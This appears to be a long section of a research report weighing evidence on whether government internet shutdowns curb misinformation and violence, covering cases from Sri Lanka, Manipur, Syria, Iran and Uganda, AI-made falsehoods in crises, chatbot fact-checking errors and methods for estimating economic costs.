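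*Turning the Tap Off* (Amarasingam, 2021) summarizes an interview study on how journalists in Sri Lanka normally check reports. Government interests heavily influence the mainstream media there, so journalists piece stories together from colleagues and eyewitnesses on social media. During the block, eyewitness posts became scarcer, and journalists found it harder to verify what had happened. All the interviewees had learned to use VPNs after the 2018 block, which softened the effect, though a reporter's VPN is of limited use if eyewitnesses don't have one.

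Hattotuwa told CPJ that the block hindered independent sites such as Groundviews, which he once edited, in ways it didn't hinder people who make misinformation. This is plausible, but nobody measured the two audiences, and Amarasingam's summary includes no example of an official falsehood that survived because of the block.

### Manipur, 2023

Violence between the Meitei majority and the Kuki minority broke out in Manipur, in northeastern India, on May 3, 2023. The state cut mobile internet the same day to stop "disinformation and false rumours" and cut all other internet access a day later. BBC's *Manipur* reports that by then people were already sharing a picture of a woman's body wrapped in plastic and claiming she was a Meitei nurse whom Kuki men had raped and murdered. The fact-checking site BOOM traced the photo to an honor killing in Delhi by the woman's parents.

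On May 4, a mob stripped two Kuki-Zomi women, paraded them naked and sexually assaulted them. According to Logically Facts, one survivor said that the attackers called it "revenge for the Churachandpur case" and that fake news was the cause. Churachandpur is the district where the nurse had supposedly died.

This is fairly strong evidence that the photo helped provoke the assault. However, ThePrint's *No one wants to talk about rapes in Manipur* dates the photo's release to "just days after" the clashes began, which would be too late to explain an attack on May 4. The BBC and BOOM both date it earlier, which fits the survivor's account better. The attackers may also have used the story as an excuse, since The Quint reports that Meitei groups had already attacked a Kuki village the night before.

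Officials cut mobile data on the first day of the violence. An earlier shutdown might have kept the photo from some of the attackers, but it would have had to begin before the violence did. The full shutdown then blocked corrections. The Quint published its first fact-check about the unrest on May 5, a day after officials cut the last internet connections, so hardly anyone in Manipur could have read it.

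*Silencing Bytes*, a doctoral research proposal by Anurag, cites The Wire's count of more than 200 days for the whole shutdown. Internet Society (2023) records that authorities partly eased it on July 25, allowing fixed lines to resume on strict conditions, including the blocking of VPNs. The chief minister announced that service would return on September 23, 143 days after the first cut. The Wire's longer count implies that the restoration was incomplete or didn't last.

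Rumors continued throughout the shutdown. Ninglun Hangal, who works with development nonprofits, told Reuters in July that more of them were circulating and "there's no way to check or clarify what is true", in a story that Astro Awani (2023) republished. Hangal had moved to a neighboring state to keep working, so some of this may be secondhand. The magazine SAAG reports that people also often dismissed genuine footage of the violence as fake. The state government's order of July 25, which Anurag quotes, kept mobile data off because officials still feared that false rumors could mobilize mobs. The order mentioned social media and also bulk text messages, which don't need the internet.

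A video of the May 4 assault surfaced only on July 19, eleven weeks later, and caused outrage across the political spectrum, according to Internet Society's *Manipur's Digital Blackout*. Rights advocates whom Anurag cites believe it could have come out much sooner without the shutdown and might have helped prevent similar attacks. The shutdown probably contributed to the delay, but it can't have been the only obstacle, because the video went viral six days before even fixed lines returned. People who had the video may have been afraid to share it.

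If a false photo could provoke revenge, a real video of men assaulting Kuki women might also have provoked attacks on Meiteis had it been released earlier, while the violence was at its worst. A government could cite this risk as a reason to keep the internet off, but it would then be hiding a serious crime from the public.

### Rumors that never spread

Nobody knows how many false stories these shutdowns prevented, because fact-checkers can list only the ones that spread. If they listed six after the Easter bombings, the list would look the same whether the block had prevented none or 24 others. A list also doesn't show how many people each story reached. A photo counts as one item whether it reaches 5,000 people during a block or 500,000 when there is no block.

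Anurag proposed interviewing ten people each from Kashmir, Manipur and Haryana, starting in July 2024, about where they got their news during shutdowns and what false information they came across. The places make a useful contrast because Kashmir's restrictions lasted 552 days from August 2019, while the 2023 shutdown in parts of Haryana lasted about three. Anurag writes in the proposal that there is a lack of evidence that shutdowns prevent misinformation or violence, but this claim comes from earlier literature, as the interviews had not yet taken place.

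Thirty interviews could show how rumors travel without the internet, but not how many fewer people heard them. The Kashmiris would also be recalling events that began almost five years earlier. Researchers could survey more people on both sides of a shutdown boundary, within a few weeks of the shutdown, and ask whether they had heard particular false stories. They could include a few invented stories to identify people who say yes to everything.

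Such a survey would also help with AI-fueled crises, where the balance between blocked rumors and blocked corrections may be different. BOOM could debunk the Manipur photo because it showed a real woman from a documented murder case, and AFP's fact-checks also relied heavily on tracing old pictures to their sources. An AI-made picture of a dead nurse would have no original to find, so corrections would probably take longer and a shutdown in the first few hours would block fewer of them. But fact-checkers would depend more on people in Churachandpur who could say that no nurse had died there, and a blackout would make those people much harder to reach.

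## Killings during blackouts: studies of war, terrorism and crackdowns

Local witnesses who can refute a false story about a murdered nurse would often also be the ones to report a real killing by soldiers. Most of the violence in the studies so far came from crowds or individual attackers. State violence needs to be counted separately, because a government that orders a shutdown usually also commands the police and the army.

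Suppose a mob kills 10 people during a shutdown instead of 20, but soldiers who are no longer on camera kill 30 people instead of 5. In a database of riots, the shutdown would look like a success, although total deaths rose from 25 to 40.

A blackout causes killings if security forces kill people they would have spared with the network on. It enables killings if the forces had already decided to attack and the blackout makes this easier, for example because victims can't warn one another. It hides killings, which may include ones it enabled, if the public learns of them late or never. It merely accompanies killings if the same crisis leads to both and neither affects the other.

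### Syria's national blackouts

Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared daily documented killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed many more people immediately before and during a blackout than on other days. The increase was largest where its forces were fighting armed opposition groups.

Gohdes offers a military explanation. Rebels used Skype to communicate and their phones' location services to find targets and calibrate weapons. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, she argues that a government facing such opponents has an incentive to cut the network when it launches an offensive. Fighting was already heavy before the blackouts started, as would be expected if the government was responding to growing resistance.

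Gohdes told EFF, a digital rights group, that she had tested for coincidence by moving each blackout up to 30 days earlier or later. Killings showed no similar rise on the false dates. Killings also didn't increase after blackouts, which counts against the idea that the outages provoked protests that the army then put down. The results don't seem to depend on the outage of November 2012, which may not have been the government's doing. Edward Snowden blamed it on a failed attempt by the US National Security Agency to infiltrate Syrian networks.

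These tests can't separate the effects of a blackout from those of the offensive it accompanied. If an army cuts the internet on the day of a planned assault, killings will rise that day even if the blackout makes no difference. Gohdes doesn't argue that shutdowns directly caused the increase. Her CPH Tech Policy Brief, a 2024 summary of her book on digital repression, counts only seven nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2014, so a few offensives could account for much of the pattern.

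### Estimating deaths that nobody recorded

A count of documented killings could mislead if blackouts also stop people from documenting them. Gohdes therefore estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded before and during blackouts.

One way to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded is to compare lists of victims compiled by different groups. Suppose one group lists 100 names, another lists 80, and 40 names appear on both. The second group found 40% of the people on the first group's list. If it found the same share of all victims, its 80 names are 40% of the total, so the total is about 200. The two lists together contain 140 different names, so about 60 deaths are missing from both.

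With more lists, researchers can use multiple systems estimation, which can allow for groups that tend to find the same victims. A report by HRDAG (2016), a human rights statistics group, used this method to estimate deaths in Syrian detention. Gohdes was one of its three authors. Four sources had documented 12,270 people who died in detention between March 2011 and December 2015, and the report estimated the true total at 17,723.

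Gohdes found no systematic change in the estimated share of deaths that went unrecorded during blackouts in Syria. That share should have risen if the government had successfully used blackouts to hide massacres. She concluded that the government wasn't using them to conceal killings, "or at least that the strategy is not working".

Her qualification matters because the estimate concerns whether deaths stayed hidden, and a government can try to hide killings and fail. Documentation groups could also have recorded a death after service returned, so a short blackout might delay the news without changing the final lists. The method can also miss deaths that no group could have found. If soldiers killed the few contacts in a village that every group relied on, the lists could still overlap well elsewhere, and the estimate would be too low.

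The timing gives some independent support for Gohdes's conclusion. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports that fighting increased significantly on the day before blackouts, whereas a government planning to hide an atrocity would presumably cut the network first. But it also reports that people who died during blackouts were more likely to be civilians, which is harder to explain if the purpose was purely military.

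### Targeted and indiscriminate killing

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared regions within Syria with each other instead of comparing days. The data run from 2013 to 2015 and include over 65,000 attacks in which government forces killed civilians (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020, *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression*). Some of Syria's 14 governorates, including Damascus and Latakia, largely stayed online, while others regularly lost service.

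Where the government provided more internet access, a larger share of its killings were targeted, meaning its forces had picked out the victim, often by arresting the person first. Where it restricted access, more of the killings were indiscriminate, as in bombing and shelling. Gohdes attributes the difference to surveillance, because security services can get names and locations from people who are online, and a government that cuts the network loses this information. The pattern was strongest in areas the government didn't fully control, since elsewhere it could rely on informants and agents.

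Territorial control could explain part of this result. The government couldn't easarily arrest people in a town that rebels held, so it might shell the town and cut its internet for the same military reason. Dyer and colleagues report that shutdowns were more frequent in opposition areas and coincided more often with indiscriminate offensives there. Bombs also destroy cables and power lines, so the violence may have caused some of the lost access. Even if Gohdes is right about surveillance, people who stay connected are not necessarily safer, because the same connection can help the government find them.

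Syria was an extreme case, but Gohdes's brief reports that nationwide disruptions are also associated with more state repression worldwide. The evidence from India is mixed. Miner found that shutdowns tended to come before military escalation, while Schiller found that excessive force by police and soldiers changed about as much in places that lost service as in places that kept it. A blackout may matter most when a government has already decided to use force.

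Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025 occurred in the same area and period as grave human rights abuses such as murder, torture and rape. This overlap does not establish that the shutdowns contributed to the abuses, because in a long war soldiers may commit such abuses in most months whether the network is on or off.

### Network disruptions and terrorism

Governments also say they cut service to stop terrorists from coordinating attacks. This was the most common official reason for national disruptions between 2016 and 2019, according to *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (Mustafa, 2022). Mustafa tested this claim by combining Access Now's records of national shutdowns, throttling and platform blocks with daily deaths and injuries from the Global Terrorism Database for 146 countries over those four years. The model adjusts for lasting differences between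 countries, for the year and month, and for the type of attack.

On days with a shutdown or throttling, there were about 1.8 more deaths and 3.1 more injuries per country than the model would otherwise predict, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences in deaths on days when governments blocked Facebook, Twitter or WhatsApp were not significant either.

Mustafa had no data on police activity. Governments often add police when they cut service, which should make shutdowns look more effective than they are, so Mustafa takes the lack of any visible reduction as a sign that shutdowns may not work. That is reasonable, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for deaths that runs from about 1.4 fewer per day to 4.9 more. Most countries have no terrorist deaths on most days, so even one fewer per day would be a large reduction, and the study can't rule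 that out.

The selection effect could also hide a benefit, if officials cut service because they have intelligence about an attack. Mustafa cites earlier research by Rydzak finding that political violence doesn't influence the decision to cut access, but Collyer and Wright found that riots in India made a shutdown more likely on the same day. Mustafa's data also include national disruptions that had nothing to do with terrorism and some platform blocks that lasted for years, so the study is a weak test of short emergency blackouts.

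Mustafa's earlier study of Pakistan found that terrorist attacks fell on the day of a phone shutdown and rose the next day, which suggests that some attackers waited. The global data show no such rebound. If the Pakistani pattern is real, a shutdown could still help when police need a day to find a specific suspect.

### Crackdowns on protest

Protest crackdowns provide better evidence of concealment than the Syrian war does. In November 2019 Iran cut mobile data and then fixed lines as security forces put down nationwide protests. Dyer and colleagues cite leaked evidence that the government deliberately delayed reconnection until the protests had ended. Early death counts were far too low. Amnesty International needed six months to identify more than 304 people security forces had killed. Even after service returned, some witnesses deleted their videos because they feared arrest.

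Gohdes concludes in her brief that the Iranian repression was meant to cover up violence and make witnesses censor themselves. Her result for Syria was different, but the two are compatible because Syrian activists had organized to document a long war and could catch up after a short outage. Iran's protests were over before the country came back online, and the government could still punish anyone who shared evidence.

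Bangladesh imposed a total shutdown for several days in July 2024, during student protests over job quotas. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) interviewed several Bangladeshis during the protests. A government minister first attributed the suspension of mobile data to rumors on social media, and later to arson at a data center. The UN human rights office estimated in February 2025 that as many as 1,400 people may have died between July 1 and August 15, 2024, and found that security forces had shot most of the victims.

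Police had started killing protesters before the total shutdown began, so the shutdown can't have caused the first deaths. It may have enabled later killings by making it harder for people to warn each other, but the UN estimate covers a much longer period than the shutdown and is not a test of this. Any concealment was temporary, partly because the government fell in August and its successor let UN investigators in.

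Tanzania's government shut down the internet for five days around the election of October 29, 2025, and stayed in power. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) lists two shutdowns in the election period, amid documented human rights abuses. On October 31, while the country was still offline, the UN human rights office cited credible reports of at least 10 deaths. By November 11 it had information suggesting that hundreds had died, and it named the shutdown as one reason it couldn't verify the figures. A Tanzanian activist quoted by Rosson and Anthonio says that security forces shot and killed thousands, but this isn't a count.

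The rise from 10 to hundreds is fairly strong evidence that the blackout hid killings at first, although early death counts are often too low even where the internet works. People still recorded the violence. The activist said they got material out in small batches during the blackout and that the recordings later became essential evidence. Amnesty International reported that security forces "took away" dead bodies, which could keep deaths out of the record long after service returns. It is unknown whether police would have fired less with the network on.

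### Iran in 2026

Iran's blackout of January 2026 began with local disruptions. From December 29, connections slowed or failed in commercial and protest areas, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. On January 8, traffic across the country fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. At first the authorities also cut Iran's domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favored users wider access.

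*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans to count the devices visible from abroad. The number fell from about 935,000 to 19,000 by January 24, a drop of 98%, and service began to return the next day. A second blackout, during the US and Israeli military campaign, ran from March 1 to May 26 and cut the number to about 1% of normal.

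Some common measurements of both blackouts were misleading. Most routes to Iranian networks stayed in the global routing tables while the national gateway discarded the traffic, so a monitor that checked only the routes would have missed the blackouts. After each blackout, the number of visible devices rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the extra devices didn't exist; equipment at the gateway was generating fake replies.

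Rosson and Anthonio cite a US-based rights group that by February 12 had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest and was investigating more than 11,730 other cases. The government published its own list of the dead, which rights groups say is far too short. The count of 7,002 covers all the unrest, so it doesn't show how many people died while the country was offline.

Rosson and Anthonio call the January blackout a clear effort to hide abuses. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, the Iranian government had defended its restrictions as a way to deter Israeli cyberattacks. That explanation would fit the January blackout poorly, since cutting landlines does little to stop foreign hackers. But it keeps people from telling a neighboring town where soldiers are shooting, so the blackout likely enabled some of the killing, whatever its purpose. There is no estimate of how many people would have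 died without it.

The evidence that the blackout hid killings is stronger. Eighteen days after service began to return, investigators still had more open cases than confirmed deaths. Part of that backlog must reflect the number of people killed, which would have overwhelmed investigators even with internet access. Once several groups have published names with dates of death, multiple systems estimation could help separate the effect of the blackout from the effect of the death toll. If a larger share of deaths went unrecorded on blackout days than on the days before January 8, Iran would differ from Syria on the test Gohdes used.

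## Crises with AI-made falsehoods: case reports since 2024

Most of the shutdowns discussed so far took place in crises with little or no AI-made content. *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (2026), a CETaS report by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, is the main attempt to list crises that did involve it. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They found at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI "information threats" played a role.

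These threats include deepfakes, networks of automated accounts that imitate real users, and data poisoning (planting false material in the sources that AI models learn from). *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) groups AI's effects by stage. People use AI to make content and spread it, and then chatbots repeat it to users who ask what is going on.

The method can find cases but can't measure how much AI contributed to them. A count of 15 also doesn't show how common the problem is unless readers know how many major crises occurred in the same period.

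CETaS makes fairly cautious claims about physical harm. According to Horton, its report found that AI content had "in some instances" complicated police work, fueled conspiracy theories and encouraged violence. In describing the cases, Stockwell doesn't identify any attack that would not have happened without AI. After the Bondi Beach terrorist attack in Australia in December 2025, for example, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. It had more than 10 million views and supported a conspiracy theory that Israel had staged the attack, but Stockwell doesn't link it to any later violence. Some of the 15 cases would probably not meet the strict definition of an AI-fueled information crisis.

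AI's share of the falsehoods also varies widely. In Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell puts it at only 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections. A year later, during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's verification team saw more misinformation made with AI than with older methods. But when Sardarizadeh covered Iran's protests in January 2026, the main problem was again old or unrelated footage, according to an interview in GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown* (2026).

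### Southport and Channel3Now

Apparently AI-made content circulated within 24 hours of the Southport murders in July 2024. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, lists xenophobic songs, cartoons that portrayed Muslim men as a threat to British women, and pictures of weapons. Some songs included calls to "hunt down" groups that the lyrics linked to the attacker.

Stockwell cites an analysis that found AI-made xenophobic material with violent narratives was three times as likely as non-synthetic content to be viewed during the riots. The violence may explain the difference just as well as the use of AI, since shocking posts tend to attract attention whether or not people make them with AI.

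AI's role in the false name is less clear. Stockwell writes that false information about the suspect originated with Channel3Now, a website that used AI to collect and republish news. According to the CETaS report, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, whoever ran the site set it up through a service that "markets itself as using AI to generate content for users seeking passive income", and used AI to repackage articles to make them look more credible. CETaS concluded that AI-generated misinformation "played a role" in spreading divisive falsehoods after the murders.

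That seems reasonable, but the evidence is mostly about how the site operated in general. It doesn't show that software invented the name, which a person could have made up in seconds. AI more plausibly helped by making a rumor look like a news report.

A parliamentary inquiry blamed the lack of facts about the suspect, which "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". This vacuum formed even though Britain left the internet on. The quickest remedy would have been for the authorities to release what they knew. A shutdown would have made that information harder to spread, although it would also have hindered the extremist groups that used the rumor to organize protests.

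A shutdown could also have deprived the authorities of information. Researchers later used SMART, an AI tool that classifies social media posts, to work out how fast the falsehoods had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. Police could use this information during a riot to decide which mosques to guard, but a shutdown would cut off the posts it comes from.

Automated accounts also spread speculation after a car rammed into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025. Inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell thinks their operators wanted to earn money from engagement. Removing all of these accounts would have left the other 60% of the speculation online.

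### India and Pakistan, May 2025

During the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people shared synthetic images of dead Pakistanis and militants as proof of India's attack. A deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister apparently conceding defeat, and AI-made videos showed drones invading Pakistani territory. Stockwell gives no view counts for any of these and doesn't say what corrected them or whether either government cut internet access.

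Stockwell emphasizes the danger of military escalation. Unlike rioters, generals and ministers have intelligence reports and secure lines, so a public shutdown would neither keep a fake video from them nor stop them from checking it. A shutdown might reduce public pressure to retaliate, but only in the country that imposed it, because people across the border would still see the video.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

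In the war between Israel and Iran the following month, officials on both sides shared AI-made content. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-made image of missile strikes, which received more than 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-made video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran that showed a precise strike blowing open the gates. The real attack did far more damage and killed civilians.

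Ordinary users shared fake pictures of destroyed Israeli fighter jets and fake videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran. Other fakes falsely linked more countries to the conflict. One showed Pakistan's defense minister claiming that his government had warned Iran of the attack, and others included claims that Nigeria was sending troops to Israel. Stockwell thinks these could have made escalation harder to prevent if they had spread more widely.

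Iran restricted internet access during the war, but it cited Israeli cyberattacks as the reason. A shutdown is a poor remedy for falsehoods that officials post, because officials can usually keep posting while the public is cut off, as Sri Lanka's government did in 2019.

The most direct way these fakes could cause physical harm was by misleading people looking for shelter. AI-made videos showed missile strikes on cities where none had taken place, and Stockwell warns that they may have added to the confusion of civilians trying to find safe areas. There is no documented case of someone going the wrong way because of these videos. A shutdown would have blocked them, but also much of the genuine information about where missiles were landing.

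### Iran during the 2026 blackout

During Iran's internet blackout of January 2026, most people watching AI-made videos of the protests were cut off from the people at them. Six days into the blackout, the monitoring company NewsGuard had identified seven such videos, with about 3.5 million views in total. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. One showed women smashing a vehicle belonging to the Basij, a paramilitary force. Another, posted by users in the United States, showed a protester changing a street sign to "Trump St". Government supporters shared videos of huge counterprotests that had not happened.

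The real audience was much larger than NewsGuard's figure. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined a video of a crowd marching at night by the light of their phones. The woman who made it said on Instagram that she had used AI and that the protests had inspired her. Her post had more than 60 million views, about 17 times as many as NewsGuard's seven videos combined. Many people downloaded the video and shared it without saying that it was AI-made. One copy, captioned with the claim that the government had turned off the street lights to hide the crowd, had over 750,000 views.

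DW had the creator's admission, and the picture also showed distorted hands and phones. A reverse image search debunked a video of a man pulling down a flag by showing that the footage came from Nepal. Both methods work from abroad. Genuine videos were much harder to confirm. Farhad Souzanchi, editor of the Canada-based fact-checking site Factnameh, told DW that checkers need to compare a video with other material from the same event, and the blackout had made such material scarce.

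This affected the two sides unequally. State media and international photo agencies covered pro-government rallies openly, so fact-checkers could authenticate those pictures fairly easily. Footage of anti-government protests came out in fragments, often without a reliable date. A news outlet that published only what it could verify would have underrepresented the protests.

The BBC's investigation of a Tehran mortuary shows how much work it took to confirm killings. The team received 392 leaked photographs showing 326 identifiable people. Many of the bodies had slips of paper dated January 9, and the surroundings matched a video the BBC had already verified. About 28 names were legible, and by publication the team had matched five of them with social media reports of deaths. The blackout slowed this work, but people still got evidence out during brief periods of connection or through satellite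 terminals.

NewsGuard and other experts say that AI videos filled an information gap left by the blackout. The blackout probably explains why the videos were so hard to refute, but it is less clear that it explains why people made them. Chopra notes that AI fabrications also followed a fatal shooting by immigration agents in Minneapolis, where the internet was working.

The blackout must have kept most people inside Iran from seeing these videos while it lasted. It contained the videos in that narrow sense, but there is little sign that they were about to cause violence there. The people who could see them were mostly abroad, and President Trump was then threatening military action over the crackdown. There is no evidence that a fake influenced his decision about military action. If one had, Iranians would have suffered the consequences without being able to see the fake or contradict it.

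The same separation occurred on a larger scale during the US and Israeli military campaign, when Iran was offline again. In March 2026, *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reported that fabricated videos, battlefield scenes and suspected fake satellite images appeared to have been viewed hundreds of millions of times.

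### Uganda's election shutdown

Uganda's blackout of January 2026 is the closest of these cases to a government cutting access to stop AI-made falsehoods, but the regulator cited misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement as its reasons, not AI. Neither *Govt shuts down Internet ahead of General Election* (Odeng and Etukuri, 2026) nor *Temporary Suspension of Public Internet Access and Selected Mobile Services* (BusinessTimes Ug, 2026), which covers the directive more fully, mentions AI or deepfakes.

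The regulator could have made that argument, because in mid-2025 a deepfake of Uganda's first lady urging people not to vote for her husband circulated widely before fact-checkers exposed it. Gore (2026), in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda's 2026 Elections*, also describes altered or AI-made pictures of rally crowds and says officials had discussed AI policy in the information technology ministry.

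No shutdown order that names deepfakes or AI-made video seems to have appeared in the news, in Uganda or elsewhere. This is weak evidence that none exists, because governments leave many orders unpublished. Orders that cite "misinformation" can also cover AI-made content without naming it.

The unusually strict directive required operators to disable VPNs on mobile networks and report any suspected breach within 30 minutes. Any operator that could not comply had to switch off its entire internet infrastructure.

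An AI-made video still got past the shutdown. On the night of January 16, the day after the vote, opposition leader Bobi Wine's party reported that a military helicopter had taken him from his home, according to People Daily's *Uganda police deny Bobi Wine's abduction claims* (2026). The police called this false, and Mwende (2026), in *Ugandan police deny reports of Bobi Wine's abduction*, reports that some of Wine's relatives had helped spread it. ISS Today's *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?* says reporters could confirm that police were at the house but not that anyone had kidnapped him. It later emerged that the video, which showed a helicopter above the house, was AI-made.

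A fake video can depict a real event, so this one doesn't settle what happened that night. His wife, Barbie Kyagulanyi, described a frightening raid. An editor told ISS Today that the shutdown made it hard to verify reports of shootings and abductions, which led to exaggeration and hearsay. Some reporters had to file their stories by text message. The video got through despite the shutdown, but ISS Today doesn't say how, or how many people saw it, so the case doesn't show how much it mattered.

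The shutdown probably kept another fake from Ugandans for a while. On January 17 a Facebook page posted an AI-made video in which Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré, seemed to urge young Africans to seize power and bypass elections. Dubawa's *Traore's video addressing African youth after Uganda election, AI-generated* (2026) links the video to Uganda's vote. The internet was off until late that evening, and Uganda had banned Facebook in 2021, so few people there could have watched it that day. No one knows whether it would have persuaded anyone to act.

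The electoral commission issued its warnings about false content days after the results, according to ISS Today. Editors said they could not use their digital platforms to tell voters what was happening when electronic voting machines failed, which added to suspicions about the election.

The regulator had its own credibility problems. On the day it ordered the shutdown, allAfrica's *Opposition Fears Digital Blackout As Uganda Tightens Grip On Internet* (2026) reported that the regulator's director had dismissed a notice of an indefinite internet suspension as "fake news". Six days later, a fake screenshot announced a second shutdown. The regulator denied it on X, according to People Daily's *Uganda dismisses claims of second internet shutdown* (2026). But measurements in OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) suggest that providers were blocking X at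 the time, so many Ugandans couldn't read the denial directly. Those who did had good reason to doubt it, given the director's earlier dismissal.

False and outdated videos were still emerging more than a week after Uganda's vote. ISS Today argues that this prolonged the period of risk because viewers could not easily tell which clips were new. Its account relies heavily on unnamed editors and does not compare the vote with an election held with the internet on. It is therefore better evidence of how the shutdown obstructed fact-checking than of whether the shutdown increased or reduced rumors.

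### Chatbots as crisis fact-checkers

People increasingly ask chatbots whether a crisis video is real. The best-documented failures involve Grok, the chatbot built into X. Stockwell and The Independent describe these:

| Event | What Grok told users | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | A video showed an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase | It was old footage of an airport in Sudan |
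| Israel-Iran war, June 2025 | Videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities were genuine | They were AI-made |
| Shooting of US activist Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | Major news outlets had named a Democrat from Utah as the shooter | The claim was false, and the person had no known link to the shooting |
| Unite the Kingdom protest in London | A Metropolitan Police video of the protest was fake | It was real; the false claim had 2 million views |
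| Bondi Beach attack, December 2025 | A deepfake image of the attack was authentic | It was AI-made |

In June 2025, the automated X accounts of the chatbot Grok and the AI search company Perplexity also erred when they seemed to support a claim that China was giving Iran active military help.

Stockwell explains that breaking news is hard for chatbots because a new event is not in their training data. The chatbot searches the web instead, where the first results may be viral posts, including the fake that the user is asking about. It then restates the falsehood in a confident, personal answer. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that language models also occasionally link to sites and posts that belong to foreign influence operations.

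These examples can't show how often models make mistakes, because researchers and reporters chose them for being wrong. They also date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But even a very good model will struggle in the first hour of a crisis if nobody has published a reliable account yet.

Chatbots have done better on subjects with plenty of evidence. Researchers tested DebunkBot, which argues against conspiracy theories, on about 2,000 people who believed in at least one. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. The result may not apply during a riot, because a years-old conspiracy theory is much easier to rebut than a video that appeared ten minutes ago.

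Services that can pass a question to a person seem more promising. The Taiwanese version of the messaging app LINE has a chatbot that compares links with earlier fact-checks. If it finds no match, the user can forward the message to human checkers. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic. During India's 2024 election, a WhatsApp service combined detection software with human experts to judge whether videos and voice notes were AI-made. Stockwell recommends more testing of both approaches because there is little research on how well they work in a crisis.

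A blackout cuts off all of these services. Losing a general chatbot that would have confirmed a fake may do no harm, but losing a service with human checkers is more serious. A small model running on a phone would still answer questions, but it would have no information about the emergency, and its answers might be guesses.

### How AI changes the earlier evidence

How AI changes the earlier findings is still a matter of inference.

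AI probably makes late shutdowns less useful. McDonald says journalists may need hours or days to verify a report, while AI-made falsehoods begin to shape opinion almost at once. If officials need four hours to establish that a video is fake and another hour to cut service, and the number of people sharing it doubles every 30 minutes, that number will have grown about a thousandfold by the time service stops. If officials skip the check and cut service after one hour, the number will only have quadrupled. But they will then sometimes cut service because of a real video of an attack, and people trying to escape the attack will lose their ph
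ones' connection.

The speed of AI also makes preventive shutdowns more tempting, with no obvious limit on their use. Anyone can now make a convincing fake before any election or religious procession, so a government could always say that one might appear. Uganda cut access two days before the vote, but this didn't keep out the helicopter video.

The maker of that video and the place it was made are unknown. Researchers have not traced any of the fakes in these cases to someone working offline during a blackout, so the phone-to-phone spread of locally made fakes remains only a possibility.

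A shutdown lasting several days could also do more damage now than in the older cases, because fact-checkers depend more on people at the scene to correct AI-made pictures. In Sri Lanka and Manipur they traced pictures to their originals, which they can't do with a picture made entirely by AI. Visible mistakes, such as the distorted hands DW pointed out, should become rarer as the software improves. Throttling that stops video but leaves calls and text working would let fact-checkers keep reaching people at the scene.

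These cases strengthen the argument that blackouts help conceal abuses. People in Manipur dismissed genuine footage as fake in 2023, and Grok wrongly labeled the police video from London as fake. In Iran, some people used AI to sharpen real protest footage so that it would spread further. Sardarizadeh warned that this can change the facts in a picture. It could also let a government cite real signs of AI editing to dismiss video of a killing. When the network is on, other witnesses can post the same scene from different angles, which makes the evidence much harder to dismiss.

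The German outages may offer the best support for cutting access in an AI-fueled crisis. Attacks on refugees fell when people lost access to hostile posts, and the AI-made songs and cartoons after Southport are more like those posts than like a false news report. A fact-check can't correct a song that calls for violence, so blocking the song loses nothing of value. But the British riots broke out across the country and lasted for days. To keep such material from potential rioters, the government would have had to cut off much of the population for most of that time, including everyone using the internet to find out which streets were safe.

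## Economic and humanitarian costs: estimates and their limits

Cutting off much of Britain for days during the 2024 riots would also have interrupted online sales, remote work and many card payments. Researchers and campaigners have estimated such costs, but their figures for one day without internet in India range from about $8 million to $8 billion.

### Multiplying output by days

Most published estimates use some version of this formula:

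cost = daily output × digital share × share of people affected × days.

Output is usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), and the digital share is the part of it that comes from online business. Suppose a region produces $10 billion a year, 10% of that is digital, and a blackout cuts off everyone for three days. The region's digital output is about $2.74 million a day, so it loses about $8.2 million over the three days.

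This assumes that all online business stops, that customers never make up for it later and that offline business carries on as usual. But some people pay cash, order by phone or buy the same thing a week later, and a shop that sells nothing online may still have to close if its customers can't pay. The adjustments below are invented, but they show how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Three-day loss |
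|---|---|
| All digital business stops, nothing else changes | $8.2 million |
| Cash, phone calls and delayed purchases replace 60% of it | $3.3 million |
| Nothing replaces it, and payment failures stop 10% of offline trade | $15.6 million |
| Both adjustments together | $10.7 million |

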